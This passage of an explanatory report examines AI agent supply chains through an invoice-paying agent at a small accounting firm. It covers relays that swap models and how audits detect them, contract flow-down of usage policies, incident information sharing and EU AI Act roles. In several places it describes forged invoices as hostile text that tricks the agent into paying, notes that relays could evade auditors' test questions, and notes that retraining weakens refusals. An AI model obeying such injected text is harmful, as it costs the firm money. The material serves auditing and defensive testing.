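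Repeating the test would clear most relays that failed by chance, but a relay that serves the right model with different settings can fail every time. A failed test is therefore good evidence that the customer isn't getting the official service, but weaker evidence that the relay has swapped the model.

Zhang and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their method, which matches a model's answers to a library of known models. In trials where they knew which model was running, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of swaps, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches out of 24. Individual matches are less certain. At two relays, the method matched what was sold as GPT-5 to a small open-weight model, yet the score on competition mathematics fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. A model that small should have done much worse, so either the relays swapped only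 some of the requests or the matches were wrong.

Partial swaps are the hardest to catch. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, and their test detected the swap only 4% of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method for partial swaps that estimates how many questions the auditor needs and what share of requests went to the substitute.

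A relay could also recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the real model, because ordinary customers rarely make requests such as asking for a random number 250 times. The method in *KBF* (2026) makes this harder by asking about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the auditor can keep replacing. It caught all 155 swaps in its trial and cleared all 16 honest services. But 16 is a small sample, and a method that wrongly accused 17% of honest services would still clear all 16 about one time in 20.

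If each answer came with a signed certificate proving which model produced it, much of this guesswork would be unnecessary. Anthropic and Google already sign parts of a model's reasoning, but these signatures let their own systems detect tampering and don't prove to an outsider which model ran. Ansari places full certificates among the developments he expects to take roughly five to ten years.

Until then, the agent vendor is best placed to run these audits because it can query the model directly. The MSP can query only the finished agent, whose built-in instructions would change the answers and could make an honest service fail the audit. The MSP can still ask the vendor which company serves the model and when the vendor last checked.

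Swapping the model could undo a managed service provider's careful choice of agent, since some models in Gray Swan's tests were far easier to trick than others.

### Models that anyone can host

An open-weight model can run on a rented server, an office computer or a laptop, and the developer usually can't see who is using it or cut them off. Ansari concludes that licences, identity checks and signatures are much less effective for these models, because these safeguards depend on a platform between the model and the user. That leaves the hardware that runs the model as the only place for an outsider to intervene, but rules for chips would apply to few accounting firms.

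The firm's protections still depend on where it gets the model. If the agent vendor uses an open-weight model through a cloud platform, the platform's account checks apply, and its filters may too. Microsoft, for instance, turns on its four-category filter by default for catalogue models that it serves through an API. If the MSP runs the same model on its own server, the accounting firm gets only the protections the MSP installs. Filters such as Llama Guard are openly available, but someone has to set them up and keep them running.

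Whoever holds the weights can also train the model further. An MSP might do this for a good reason, such as teaching the model to read a supplier's invoices, but further training can weaken the model's refusals. Ansari distinguishes these refusals from controls outside the model. A separate filter, a payment limit or a platform's power to suspend an account can keep working after someone retrains the model, unless that person also controls them.

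Testing the model again after each change would help. Ansari rates reports of such tests as adequate against a retrained model, but he marks that rating for reconsideration because a dishonest firm could skip the tests or submit a different model for testing.

Open weights have one safety advantage over access through a relay. A firm that runs the model itself can check that its files match the ones the developer published, so nobody can swap the model without the firm knowing. Zhang and colleagues recommend open weights to researchers who don't need the most capable models.

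When the MSP chooses between a closed and an open model for the invoice agent, the model's resistance to hostile text probably matters more to the risk than the loss of the developer's filters, because the usual content filters would let a polite forged invoice through anyway. If the MSP chooses an open model, it should use forged invoices to test the exact version it installs, and repeat the test after any further training.

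## How contracts pass safety terms down the chain

Testing can show an MSP how a model behaves, but it doesn't limit what people may use the model for. Developers do that with usage policies, which ban activities such as fraud and writing malware. A usage policy is part of a contract, and a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, a principle lawyers call privity. The accounting firm has a contract with its MSP and with nobody else in the chain. If an employee used the invoice agent to write scam emails, the developer couldn't sue the firm for breaking a policy the firm had never accepted. (Courts can also hold companies liable without a contract, as a later section explains.)

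Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow "Customer and its Users" to use the service only in line with the usage policy, and "Users" includes the customer's own customers. In practice, this makes the company that signed the terms answerable for users who didn't sign and so aren't bound by them. If the agent vendor bought access from Anthropic and the accounting firm misused the agent, the vendor would be in breach.

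### Reaching a customer who never signed

The simplest solution is for the final customer to accept the developer's or cloud company's terms directly, even though it pays someone else. Under Cloud Bridge's *Terms and Conditions* (2026), a contract for firms that resell AWS, a separate agreement between the customer and AWS governs the customer's account. Anthropic (2024) used the same method for models sold on Google's Vertex platform, where the customer contracted with both Anthropic and Google.

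A customer may accept a vendor's terms just by placing an order. The US reseller Connection treats a customer that orders, enables or uses a product from Google's marketplace as having accepted the vendor's agreement. The terms are on public web pages, and Google can update its own. Because the contracts link to these pages, nobody has to amend hundreds of contracts whenever a policy changes, but an office manager may never learn of the change. If the MSP places the order, it may also be unclear whether the accounting firm authorised the MSP to accept terms on its behalf.

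Another solution is a flow-down clause, a contract term that requires a buyer to impose the same duty on those it sells to or hires. For a ban on fraud to reach the accounting firm this way, the agent vendor would have to pass it to the distributor, the distributor to the MSP and the MSP to the firm. If the MSP's standard contract left it out, the ban would not bind the firm. Even if every company passed it on, only the MSP could normally enforce it against the firm. A developer that wants to enforce the term needs the MSP's contract to give it that right. English law has allowed contracts to give outsiders such rights since 1999.

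A developer can also cut off access. Anthropic may suspend a customer, without liability for the resulting losses, if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the usage policy. Suspension is much faster than a lawsuit and works even on users who never accepted the policy. But it stops the agent at every firm the vendor serves through that account, not just at the offender. The vendor therefore has a strong reason to find the offender and cut it off first, but its own contracts must give it the right to do so.

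### What Google's addendum requires of a reseller

Under Google Cloud's Advanced AI Safety Addendum, Google stores and reviews prompts sent to certain powerful models. The addendum combines a flow-down clause with direct rights for Google. In the version dated May 27, 2026, if Google has appointed a company to resell or supply its cloud products, "Customer" means that company, and "use of" or "access to" the advanced AI means "resale and/or supply" of it.

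A reseller must accept the addendum before it sells these models. But Google will store prompts written by employees of the reseller's customers, and those customers may not have agreed to any of the addendum's terms.

A separate clause applies when the reseller supplies a "Non-TOS Customer". The addendum doesn't define this term, but it most likely means a customer that hasn't accepted Google's own terms of service. The reseller's contract with such a customer must impose obligations equivalent to those in the addendum and give Google rights it can enforce directly.

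The reseller therefore has to find out which of its customers have accepted Google's terms and amend its contracts with the rest before supplying the model. Many standard contracts say that only the parties can enforce them, and a reseller would have to change that wording too. Google gives 30 days' notice before it adds a generally available product to the list of advanced AI, so a reseller whose contracts name particular models may have to amend them again within that time.

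The addendum mainly passes down the customer's consent to storage and review. It doesn't require the reseller to verify who its customers are, test the model or look for misuse, although Google's main agreement may impose other duties. Google reviews prompts to ensure "safe and compliant use" of the models, but because the addendum substitutes resale for use, the reseller's terms literally refer to safe and compliant resale. The equivalent obligations in the customer's contract cover the customer's own conduct.

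These terms probably wouldn't cover the accounting firm, because its agent vendor builds a product on the model and doesn't resell the model. Unless Google has appointed the vendor as a reseller or supplier, the addendum doesn't require the vendor to get the firm's agreement before Google stores the firm's emails, though data protection law may.

### A developer's terms beside a distributor's

Contracts further down the chain cover products in general and include a short section on AI. Pax8 (2026) publishes the terms on which MSPs buy from its marketplace, and the current version took effect on September 15. The table compares these terms with Anthropic's commercial terms, in which the "customer" could be an agent vendor.

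| Subject | Developer (Anthropic) | Distributor (Pax8) |
|---|---|---|
| Following the rules | The customer and its users must comply | The MSP must ensure that its customers comply |
| Resale | Only with the developer's express approval | The MSP may resell; its customers may not |
| Suitability and human review | The customer decides | The MSP is "solely responsible" |
| Quality | "As is", with no promise of accuracy | "As is", with no promise of accuracy |
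| Claims by outsiders | The developer covers intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims over its data and its users' breaches of policy | The MSP covers claims arising from its own and its customers' use |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees, for both sides, except for the claims in the row above | Two months' payments, for the distributor only |
| Changes to the terms | Usually 30 days after notice | On posting, or as an email states |

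In both contracts, the seller passes the job of supervising the AI to the buyer. Anthropic's customer must decide where a person should review the model's outputs. Pax8's MSPs are solely responsible for judging whether an AI product is suitable, adding safeguards and ensuring adequate human oversight. That term applies only between Pax8 and the MSP, so it doesn't release the agent vendor from its own agreement with the developer. The accounting firm has a right to demand that someone review its payments only if its contract with the MSP includes that right.

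Many contracts between MSPs and customers probably don't pass safety terms down. Business of Tech warns that if an MSP's agreement doesn't cover who governs an agent, the client's lawyer will fill the gap after an incident. A few lines would be enough to assign responsibility for the invoice agent's payment limit, reviews and off switch.

Protection doesn't pass down as readily as duties. Anthropic promises to defend its customer against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but the promise doesn't extend to the customer's customers. It also excludes claims from combining the model with other technology, as an agent vendor does. Pax8 forbids MSPs to give warranties on its behalf or a vendor's, so an MSP that assures the accounting firm the agent is safe does so at its own risk. Some resellers limit their role further. The order form for other companies' cloud services in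 CDW's *Terms and Conditions* describes the seller as a "rebiller/reseller".

The usage policy wouldn't help with the forged invoice even if every company passed it on perfectly, because the accounting firm hasn't used the agent for anything the policy bans and the forger has no contract with anyone. Usage policies govern what people do with an AI system, so to protect the firm from its own agent, somebody would have to promise that the agent behaves in a particular way.

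### Caps and missing promises

A company that breaks a promise may still owe little. If the MSP buys the invoice agent on Pax8's terms and pays £20 a month for each of its 4,800 users, the cap of two months' payments would be £192,000. That would easily cover one forged invoice of £4,200. But if a faulty product made all 120 customers pay such an invoice, they would lose £504,000, and the cap would cover 38% of it. The MSP might recover nothing, because Pax8 sells products "as is" and excludes indirect losses. A cap based on recent payments is also lowest when a product is new, which is when its faults are most likely to appear.

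Liability caps are common in ordinary software contracts too. The widely quoted evidence that AI contracts are worse is about warranties. Reportedly, only 17% of AI contracts promise that the product will work as documented, compared with 42% of contracts for ordinary online software. These figures come from an undated post on a Stanford Law School site, Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025), an article on a law firm's blog, repeated them, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, took them from that article for a note.

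Mack reports that 17% of the AI contracts included "warranties related to compliance with documentation". The share that explicitly committed the vendor to complying with all applicable laws was also 17%, compared with 36% for ordinary online software. AI vendors were slightly more likely to cap their own liability, at 88% compared with 81% in the wider market.

The data came from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts as fair. Mack compared "a sampling of contracts" without giving its size. The post reports that 17%, 33%, 38%, 88% and 92% of AI contracts had various features. If these figures all describe one sample, it contained at least 24 contracts, the smallest number that produces all five after rounding. In a sample of 24, 17% would be four contracts, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 36%. That whole range is below 42%, so a real difference is likely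 if the sample was representative, which nobody outside TermScout can check. An author biography published later lists Mack as TermScout's chief executive, and the company gains business if buyers worry about unfair contracts.

A warranty that a product will match its documentation is only as useful as the documentation. A promise that the invoice agent will match its manual means almost nothing if the manual describes it as "an intelligent payments assistant", but becomes a safety promise if the manual states that the agent never pays a new supplier without a person's approval. An MSP with little bargaining power might find it easier to get a sentence added to the manual than a clause added to the contract.

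### How often licence terms survive

Nobody seems to have measured how often resellers pass usage policies on to their customers. The closest evidence comes from the licences that developers attach to open models. Users don't sign these licences, but some forbid particular uses, such as surveillance, and contain flow-down clauses that require anyone who passes the model on to pass on the restrictions too.

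Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence details for 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and traced popular ones into about 140,000 software projects on GitHub. They searched each project's code for commands that load a model, then compared the project's licence with the model's. The two licences conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 pairings of a model and an application. In nearly all of these conflicts, the application had a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, while the model's licence was more restrictive.

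If every link in a chain independently lost terms at the 35.5% rate, 64.5% of terms would survive one link, 42% two (0.645²) and 27% three (0.645³). This is only an illustration, because the 35.5% describes a single link and concerns open licences, not paid resale.

The study's other results suggest that losses are not independent. The researchers also found conflicts in 17.5% of moves from a dataset to a model trained on it. Multiplying the conflict-free rates for the two steps predicts that 53% of dataset licences would reach the application without a conflict (0.825 × 0.645). When the researchers compared datasets with applications directly, 75% did. The three comparisons cover different sets of links, so the rates needn't multiply exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that multiplying overstates the losses.

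For safety terms, though, 35.5% may be far too low, because most models in the study had permissive licences, which contain few restrictions to lose. Among models whose licences restrict how people may use them, only 0.4% of the links led to an application with a licence of the same kind. At that rate, the terms almost always disappear at the first link, so the length of the chain hardly matters.

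How serious this is depends on what counts as a violation. When the researchers applied the European Commission's licence compatibility rules, which don't cover AI-specific licences, the conflict rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%. They also confirmed only that an application's code loads a model, and many such programs probably download the model from its original page when they run. A programmer can reasonably put a permissive licence on such code, since the model still comes with its own terms, though the user may never see them.

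A follow-up study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined whether a model's licence paperwork reaches the applications built on it. The study looked at models with permissive licences, which still require anyone who redistributes them to keep the licence text and copyright notice. Even when a model's page included both, only 5.75% of the applications kept the model's notice. General carelessness about licences can't explain this, because 74.2% of the applications had complete paperwork for their own code. Among the models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, so there was often none to pass on. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* found that almost 70% of about 2.9 million models had no licence at all.

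Paid resale should pass terms on more reliably, because companies sign contracts, send invoices and can cut off a customer that breaks the rules. In a preliminary figure from the 2025 study, 81.5% of projects using models that developers sell through an API also carried permissive licences. The developer's terms may still cover the people who run these projects, since they usually need an account with the developer and must accept its terms to get one. But if an agent vendor supplies the account, its customers can use the model without accepting those terms themselves.

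### When the buyer is the US government

Flow-down clauses should work best in government purchasing, where the buyer is huge, writes the contract and can send auditors. The US Department of Defense (DoD) has used them for cybersecurity for years. Under DFARS 252.204-7012, a contractor that holds certain sensitive but unclassified information must apply a standard set of security controls. It must also put the clause in every subcontract that involves such information, as Bradley Arant Boult Cummings (2019) explained when the department was preparing to check contractors' compliance.

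The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) assessed ten academic and research contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. One had no incident response plan. The office blamed the department's own contracting officers, who had not verified compliance. A 2020 rule required them to check, but it covered only new contracts and extensions, so it did not apply to the contracts in the audit.

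A sample of ten contractors is too small to estimate a failure rate, and the auditors tested security controls, not whether the clause appeared in subcontracts. But these firms dealt with the department directly. A subcontractor two links away is harder to inspect and may never have dealt with the department at all, so compliance further down the chain is unlikely to be better.

Under the clause, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. The number of unreported incidents is unknown, so it is unclear whether this is a good result.

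The department has since begun to require outside certification for some contracts. But a 2025 audit found that the process for authorising certifiers had no formal quality assurance to confirm that each one met the prerequisites, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole US government, now wants to apply flow-down to AI. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined the contractor as whoever contracts directly with GSA, which would include a reseller. That contractor would have been responsible for every company that supplied, ran or licensed the AI system.

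After industry objections, GSA published a new draft clause on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The document requested comments until August 3 and was not a binding rule. The clause would apply when a large language model processes government data, except when the model is built into a common commercial product or its use is incidental. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that GSA intends the clause for government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue through which resellers sell to many agencies.

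The new draft divides the supply chain into four roles, each with its own flow-down clause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A "developer" makes the model, an "operator" hosts it, an "integrator" selects and configures it for a particular use, and a "service provider" delivers the finished product to the government. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the clauses would reach companies that have no government contract of their own.

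A reseller that only handles the order and the invoice doesn't fit neatly into any of the four roles. But if it holds the contract with GSA, it is the contractor and has to work out which role each of its suppliers fills. It could then show due diligence by passing the clauses on or by getting each supplier to sign a statement that it has met the requirements. It would have to disclose every model involved, give 30 days' notice before a model changed, and, within seven days, report any change it identified that weakened a model's safety guardrails. A reseller that never tests the model will rarely identify such a change, so the seven-day deadline would put the most pressure on resellers that test the most.

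Carahsoft, which resells to the US government, lists Anthropic's standard terms among the supplier agreements for its sales on the schedule. The proposed clause would override any conflicting commercial terms, but only between GSA and the reseller, so the reseller could owe the government information that the developer had never promised to supply.

Sellers argue that neither route to due diligence would work. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the government, wrote in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that major developers use "standardized, non-negotiable terms of service" and don't sign statements for individual contracts. It asked GSA to accept published security certificates instead, and to excuse a contractor if a developer refused to cooperate despite the contractor's reasonable efforts. PSC (2026), another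 contractors' association, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A company that gives its model away may have no contract with the seller to add a clause to.

Both groups would benefit from lighter duties, and developers might be more flexible if federal sales depended on it. Still, the claim about bargaining power is plausible for smaller sellers. An exemption for reasonable efforts would leave a gap wherever the developer refuses, and security certificates wouldn't fill it because they don't cover how a model behaves.

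The Coalition's most useful suggestion is that GSA negotiate with the main developers itself and publish a list of those that have accepted its terms. Each reseller could then choose from the list without winning concessions from a much larger company. A wholesale distributor could do the same for small businesses, since one as large as Pax8 has far more influence over an agent vendor than an MSP with 120 customers. Pax8's partner terms promise 30 days' notice before it withdraws a product, but no notice when the model behind a product changes.

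## How knowledge of risks and incidents travels

An MSP needs to hear from further up the chain about changes of model, test results, known failures and the limits of what an agent is fit to do. Other knowledge has to travel up. If a forged email gets past the invoice agent, the agent vendor and the developer need to know what the email contained and how the accounting firm's agent was set up to fix the weakness for everybody else. Reed and colleagues write that knowledge of risks stays with the company that has it, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. The invoice example has other obstacles too, and the table lists the most likely ones at each link.

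| Link | Should go down | Should go up | Likely obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and cloud platform | Test results, known failures, model changes | Signs of misuse | Customers' privacy, trade secrets |
| Cloud platform and agent vendor | Notice of changes and withdrawals | Attacks that fooled the model | The vendor would have to reveal its instructions to the model |
| Agent vendor and distributor | Tests of the finished agent | Complaints about the product | The channel exists for orders and bills |
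| Distributor and MSP | Warnings about the product | Incidents at customers | The MSP may fear blame |
| MSP and accounting firm | Limits of use, in plain language | Losses, near misses, new ways of paying suppliers | The office manager may not know what is worth reporting |

### How far each firm can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm can't see its own supply chain. A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies those deal with, but may know nothing about anyone further away. This limit of one or two steps is a rule of thumb, because the paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how far firms can see.

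The chain in the invoice example runs from the developer through the cloud platform, agent vendor, distributor and MSP to the accounting firm. Suppose each company can see exactly two steps in both directions. The developer can see only as far as the vendor, and the accounting firm can see only as far as the distributor, so neither knows the other is there. No company can see all six, but the vendor can see everyone except the accounting firm, which the MSP can see. The vendor and the MSP could therefore trace the whole chain by sharing what they know.

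Others may know that a company is in the chain without knowing what it did. For instance, several companies can each add a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company can see only its own prompt, although the prompts act on the model together. An MSP that tells the invoice agent to ask before paying can't check whether the vendor has told the agent to avoid bothering staff.

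Cobbe and colleagues doubt that rules built on risk assessment suit these chains, because often no company understands the whole chain. That view seems too pessimistic for the invoice agent, which the MSP can test with forged invoices without knowing how the developer trained the model. The result may not hold after the next model update, though.

### What distance does to information

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a similar idea mathematically. It represents the chain as a graph in which each point is a model or dataset and each arrow runs from a component to something built with it. In this graph, a firm knows the components up to *m* arrows back. Connections between components further back are called "hidden interactions".

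Suppose the agent vendor buys a fraud filter from a second company to check the invoice agent's work. If the agent and the filter each miss 10% of forged invoices and fail independently, only 1% get past both. But if both products run on the same developer's model, they may miss the same forgeries, and up to 10% could get through. A vendor that knows only its direct suppliers would believe it had two separate safeguards.

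The paper also proves a result about explanations that pass from company to company. In its example, a hiring tool relies on other firms' models to read CVs and score candidates. Each firm estimates how much each input affected its own model's output, and the last firm combines these estimates to explain the decision. For a single line of *d* models, the expected squared error of the final explanation satisfies

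final error ≤ C₃^(d−1) × first error + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))

The constants C₃ and C₄ depend on how large and how noisy the explanations are. If C₃ is 2, and C₄ and the first error are both 1, the limit is 3 for two models and 15 for four. The limit grows exponentially only when C₃ is above 1.

The researchers then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data. They compared the combined explanations with ones computed by someone with access to every model. The two agreed less as the chain grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more to get a different result.

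This result applies where each firm adds a model and works from someone else's estimate. Distributors and most MSPs add no model. They can forward a vendor's test report as a file, which loses no accuracy when copied, so they are more likely to fail to send the report than to distort it.

### Mapping the chain from public documents

Outsiders can sometimes see connections that the firms themselves can't. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model developers and searched Google for each one's deals and partnerships, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom from the more than 13,000 documents they found. The full dataset names about 9,700 organisations. Filtering, which included removing those that rarely appeared, left a network of 4,520 organisations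 and 37,472 links.

They checked 50 randomly chosen records against the original documents. Every detail they checked was right in 45 of them. One record wrongly described a completed deal as proposed, and they couldn't check the other four, in some cases because the page had disappeared. The map's contents therefore seem fairly accurate, although with so small a sample the true error rate could be as high as about 12%.

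The map is much less reliable as evidence that a link doesn't exist. It omits private deals and relies mainly on English-language sources, and about 80% of its links rest on a single document for the month in question. Its coverage is best near the big developers. Pax8's IT partners alone outnumber the organisations in the whole dataset by nearly five to one, so most MSPs must be missing. The accounting firm would almost certainly be missing too, since nobody issues a press release about installing an agent at a 40-person firm.

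The best-connected 10% of companies account for 80% of the recorded relationships. This measures how often public documents mention a relationship, not how much money or data passes through it. But if supply is similarly concentrated, a warning from a handful of developers and cloud platforms would apply to a very large share of agents. It would be hard to get that warning to the thousands of small firms that run those agents.

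### What vendors and developers disclose

Publishing information where anyone can read it is the simplest way past the horizon. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the companies behind 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items (56%). The share was 66% for agents built for business workflows, the group most like the invoice agent.

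The researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself and not just on the underlying model.

Companies disclose more about security compliance. All but five of the agents had at least one documented compliance standard. HubSpot, which sells software for sales and marketing teams, lists several certifications for its Breeze agents and names the company that tested the system's security by trying to break in, but doesn't disclose the test's methods or results.

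The Index covers only public information, and a vendor may share more with a large buyer under a confidentiality agreement. An MSP with 120 small customers is less likely to get such an agreement. Every company had four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies made substantive comments. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight categories, so it is possible to disclose information in every category.

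Open models come with even less information about risks. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) covers 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face as of June 2024. Developers had documented some evaluation for 15.9% of them and risks or limitations for 2.2%, or about 10,000 models. Many of the rest are hobby projects that no business would install, so documentation is probably more common among models in commercial use. However, among 789 models on a popular leaderboard, the better performers were less likely to have their risks documented, so an MSP that picks a model by its ranking may be choosing from the less well-documented ones.

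Large developers' disclosure has also worsened on one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they publish, and its average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Changes in the questions or the companies covered may explain part of the fall. One major gap is information about what happens after a model's release, which a developer can report only if somebody further down the chain shares it.

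### Claude inside Maven

In a prominent case involving an intermediary, Anthropic could not see how the US military was using Claude. Palantir, a data analytics company, supplies software to the US Department of Defense. According to Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*, Anthropic partnered with Palantir in 2024 to offer Claude to the department, which came to use the model mainly through Palantir. Karp, Palantir's CEO, told Mathews, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs."

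On February 28, 2026, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations investigated and concluded that the missile was probably a US-made Tomahawk. US Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which reportedly used Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Public sources do not establish that Claude played any part in the strike.

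In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the company had no access and "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web found the two statements hard to reconcile, since a company that doesn't know how its model was used can't know whether anyone followed its rule.

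Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon, its customer, has the records that could show whether it was. In June, Amnesty International USA reported that a Senate committee had voted to restrict the defence secretary's travel funds until he released the investigation. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek.

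An earlier dispute suggests that it can be difficult for a developer even to ask how its models are used. A senior Pentagon official alleged that Palantir had told the department that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used its models in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. On either account, Palantir wasn't routinely telling Anthropic which operations involved Claude.

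Public incident databases don't fill this gap, because they depend on the same press reports. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) has a more definite headline than its contents support, since the entry notes uncertainty about how the military used Claude.

Wartime secrecy makes this an extreme case. A developer can sometimes insist on seeing more. Anthropic, for example, requires Google Cloud's customers to share logged data for its most powerful models. But when the intermediary runs the system and the customer keeps the records, a developer may have no way to find out whether anyone follows its usage policy.

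### Ways to extend the horizon

One fix is a component list for AI, like the parts lists some software companies already supply. The invoice agent's list would name the model and its version, the company hosting it, the filters and the tools. If the developer then found a flaw in that version, the MSP could look up which of its 120 customers were using it. One product's list reveals nothing about customers, but the MSP's combined list would show an attacker whom to target. Lists also go out of date. Cobbe and colleagues note that the firms in a supply chain can differ each time a system runs. A gateway that picks a new model for each task would have to list every model it might use.

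A duty to report incidents would send knowledge the other way. The EU AI Act requires some information to be shared, as the next section explains. Suppose a new kind of forged email fools the agent at one customer in 1,000 each month. An MSP with 120 customers would see a case about once every eight months and might put it down to bad luck. A distributor whose MSPs served 800,000 businesses with the same agent would hear of 800 cases a month if everyone reported them. Only a company that collects reports from many MSPs can see the pattern.

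Reports can expose a customer, though. The forged email may name the accounting firm's staff and suppliers, and the firm may not want anyone to know that it lost money. The MSP could remove the names and keep what the vendor mostly needs, which is the hostile text, the model version, the agent's permissions and whether a person approved the payment. Persuading an MSP to report its own mistake would be harder. Many vendors could build on an existing channel, since 18 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index have a programme for reporting security flaws or paying people who find them.

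Agent identifiers would help outsiders report problems, because a bank or supplier that receives a strange request first has to know that an agent sent it. Only seven of the 30 agents have published, stable technical details that a website can use to recognise them, and six look like an ordinary Chrome browser to websites. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. It adds a signature made with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes.

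That signature identifies the product but not the customer. Tracing a payment to the accounting firm would require the identifier to include a number for each installation. Only the MSP would have to know which number belongs to which firm, so the bank could report a problem to the vendor without naming the customer. But if the number never changed, anyone who saw enough requests could work out whom the firm pays and when.

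Signed logs reveal the most about an incident. After a loss, investigators often can't tell from the wrong payment alone which component failed, because different causes can produce the same output, as Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues point out. They need a record of each step. In one common design, each log entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting or editing an entry breaks the sequence. The signature shows who made the record but doesn't prove that it was true or complete.

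The full log for the invoice agent would contain the firm's emails, suppliers and bank details. The managed service provider could keep the log and send the vendor only the latest fingerprint each day. After an incident, the provider could hand over the relevant entries with the fingerprints of the rest, and the vendor could check them against the daily fingerprints to confirm that nobody had since altered the entries.

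Identity checks on customers would help a cloud platform learn what its buyers intend to do. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such checks reach only one or two steps down the supply chain. They also note that a firm may not know what to record because it may not know who will later ask it to account for its actions. An MSP and a vendor can settle this before installation by agreeing which details of an incident to record, how long to keep them, and whom to call.

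## What the EU AI Act asks of each party

An MSP and an agent vendor can agree in a contract who reports what to whom. The EU AI Act also requires certain firms in the chain to check products, hand over documents, stop sales and report problems. These duties depend on a firm's legal role, and one firm can hold several roles. An MSP can take on a role with more duties by putting its logo on an agent. Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, and the rules for those systems do not apply yet.

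### High-risk systems and the new dates

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale under the laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Or its provider may intend it for certain uses in the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include education and employment. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Neither annex covers paying invoices.

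The rules were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 for Annex I products. On July 24, 2026, the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the dates to December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

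Mayer Brown reports that systems already in service when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption may be short for agents. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses how often AI systems change. A vendor that replaced the model behind a hiring agent might well have changed the agent's design significantly.

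### Who holds which role

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. An importer is a firm in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of a non-EU company. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available on the EU market, according to the definitions in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*. A reseller with three employees can therefore be a distributor, even if it doesn't describe itself as one.

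If the accounting firm and its MSP were in Ireland, the firms in its chain would most likely hold the roles in the table.

| Firm | Most likely role | Other roles it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Provider of a system, if it sells its own agent |
| Cloud platform | None, if it only serves another company's model | Provider of its own models and agents |
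| Agent vendor | Provider of the agent | Deployer of agents in its own office |
| Wholesale distributor | Distributor | Importer, if it brings in a foreign vendor's agent |
| Reseller or MSP | Distributor | Importer, deployer or provider |
| Integrator | Provider of what it builds under its own name | Distributor of products it passes on |
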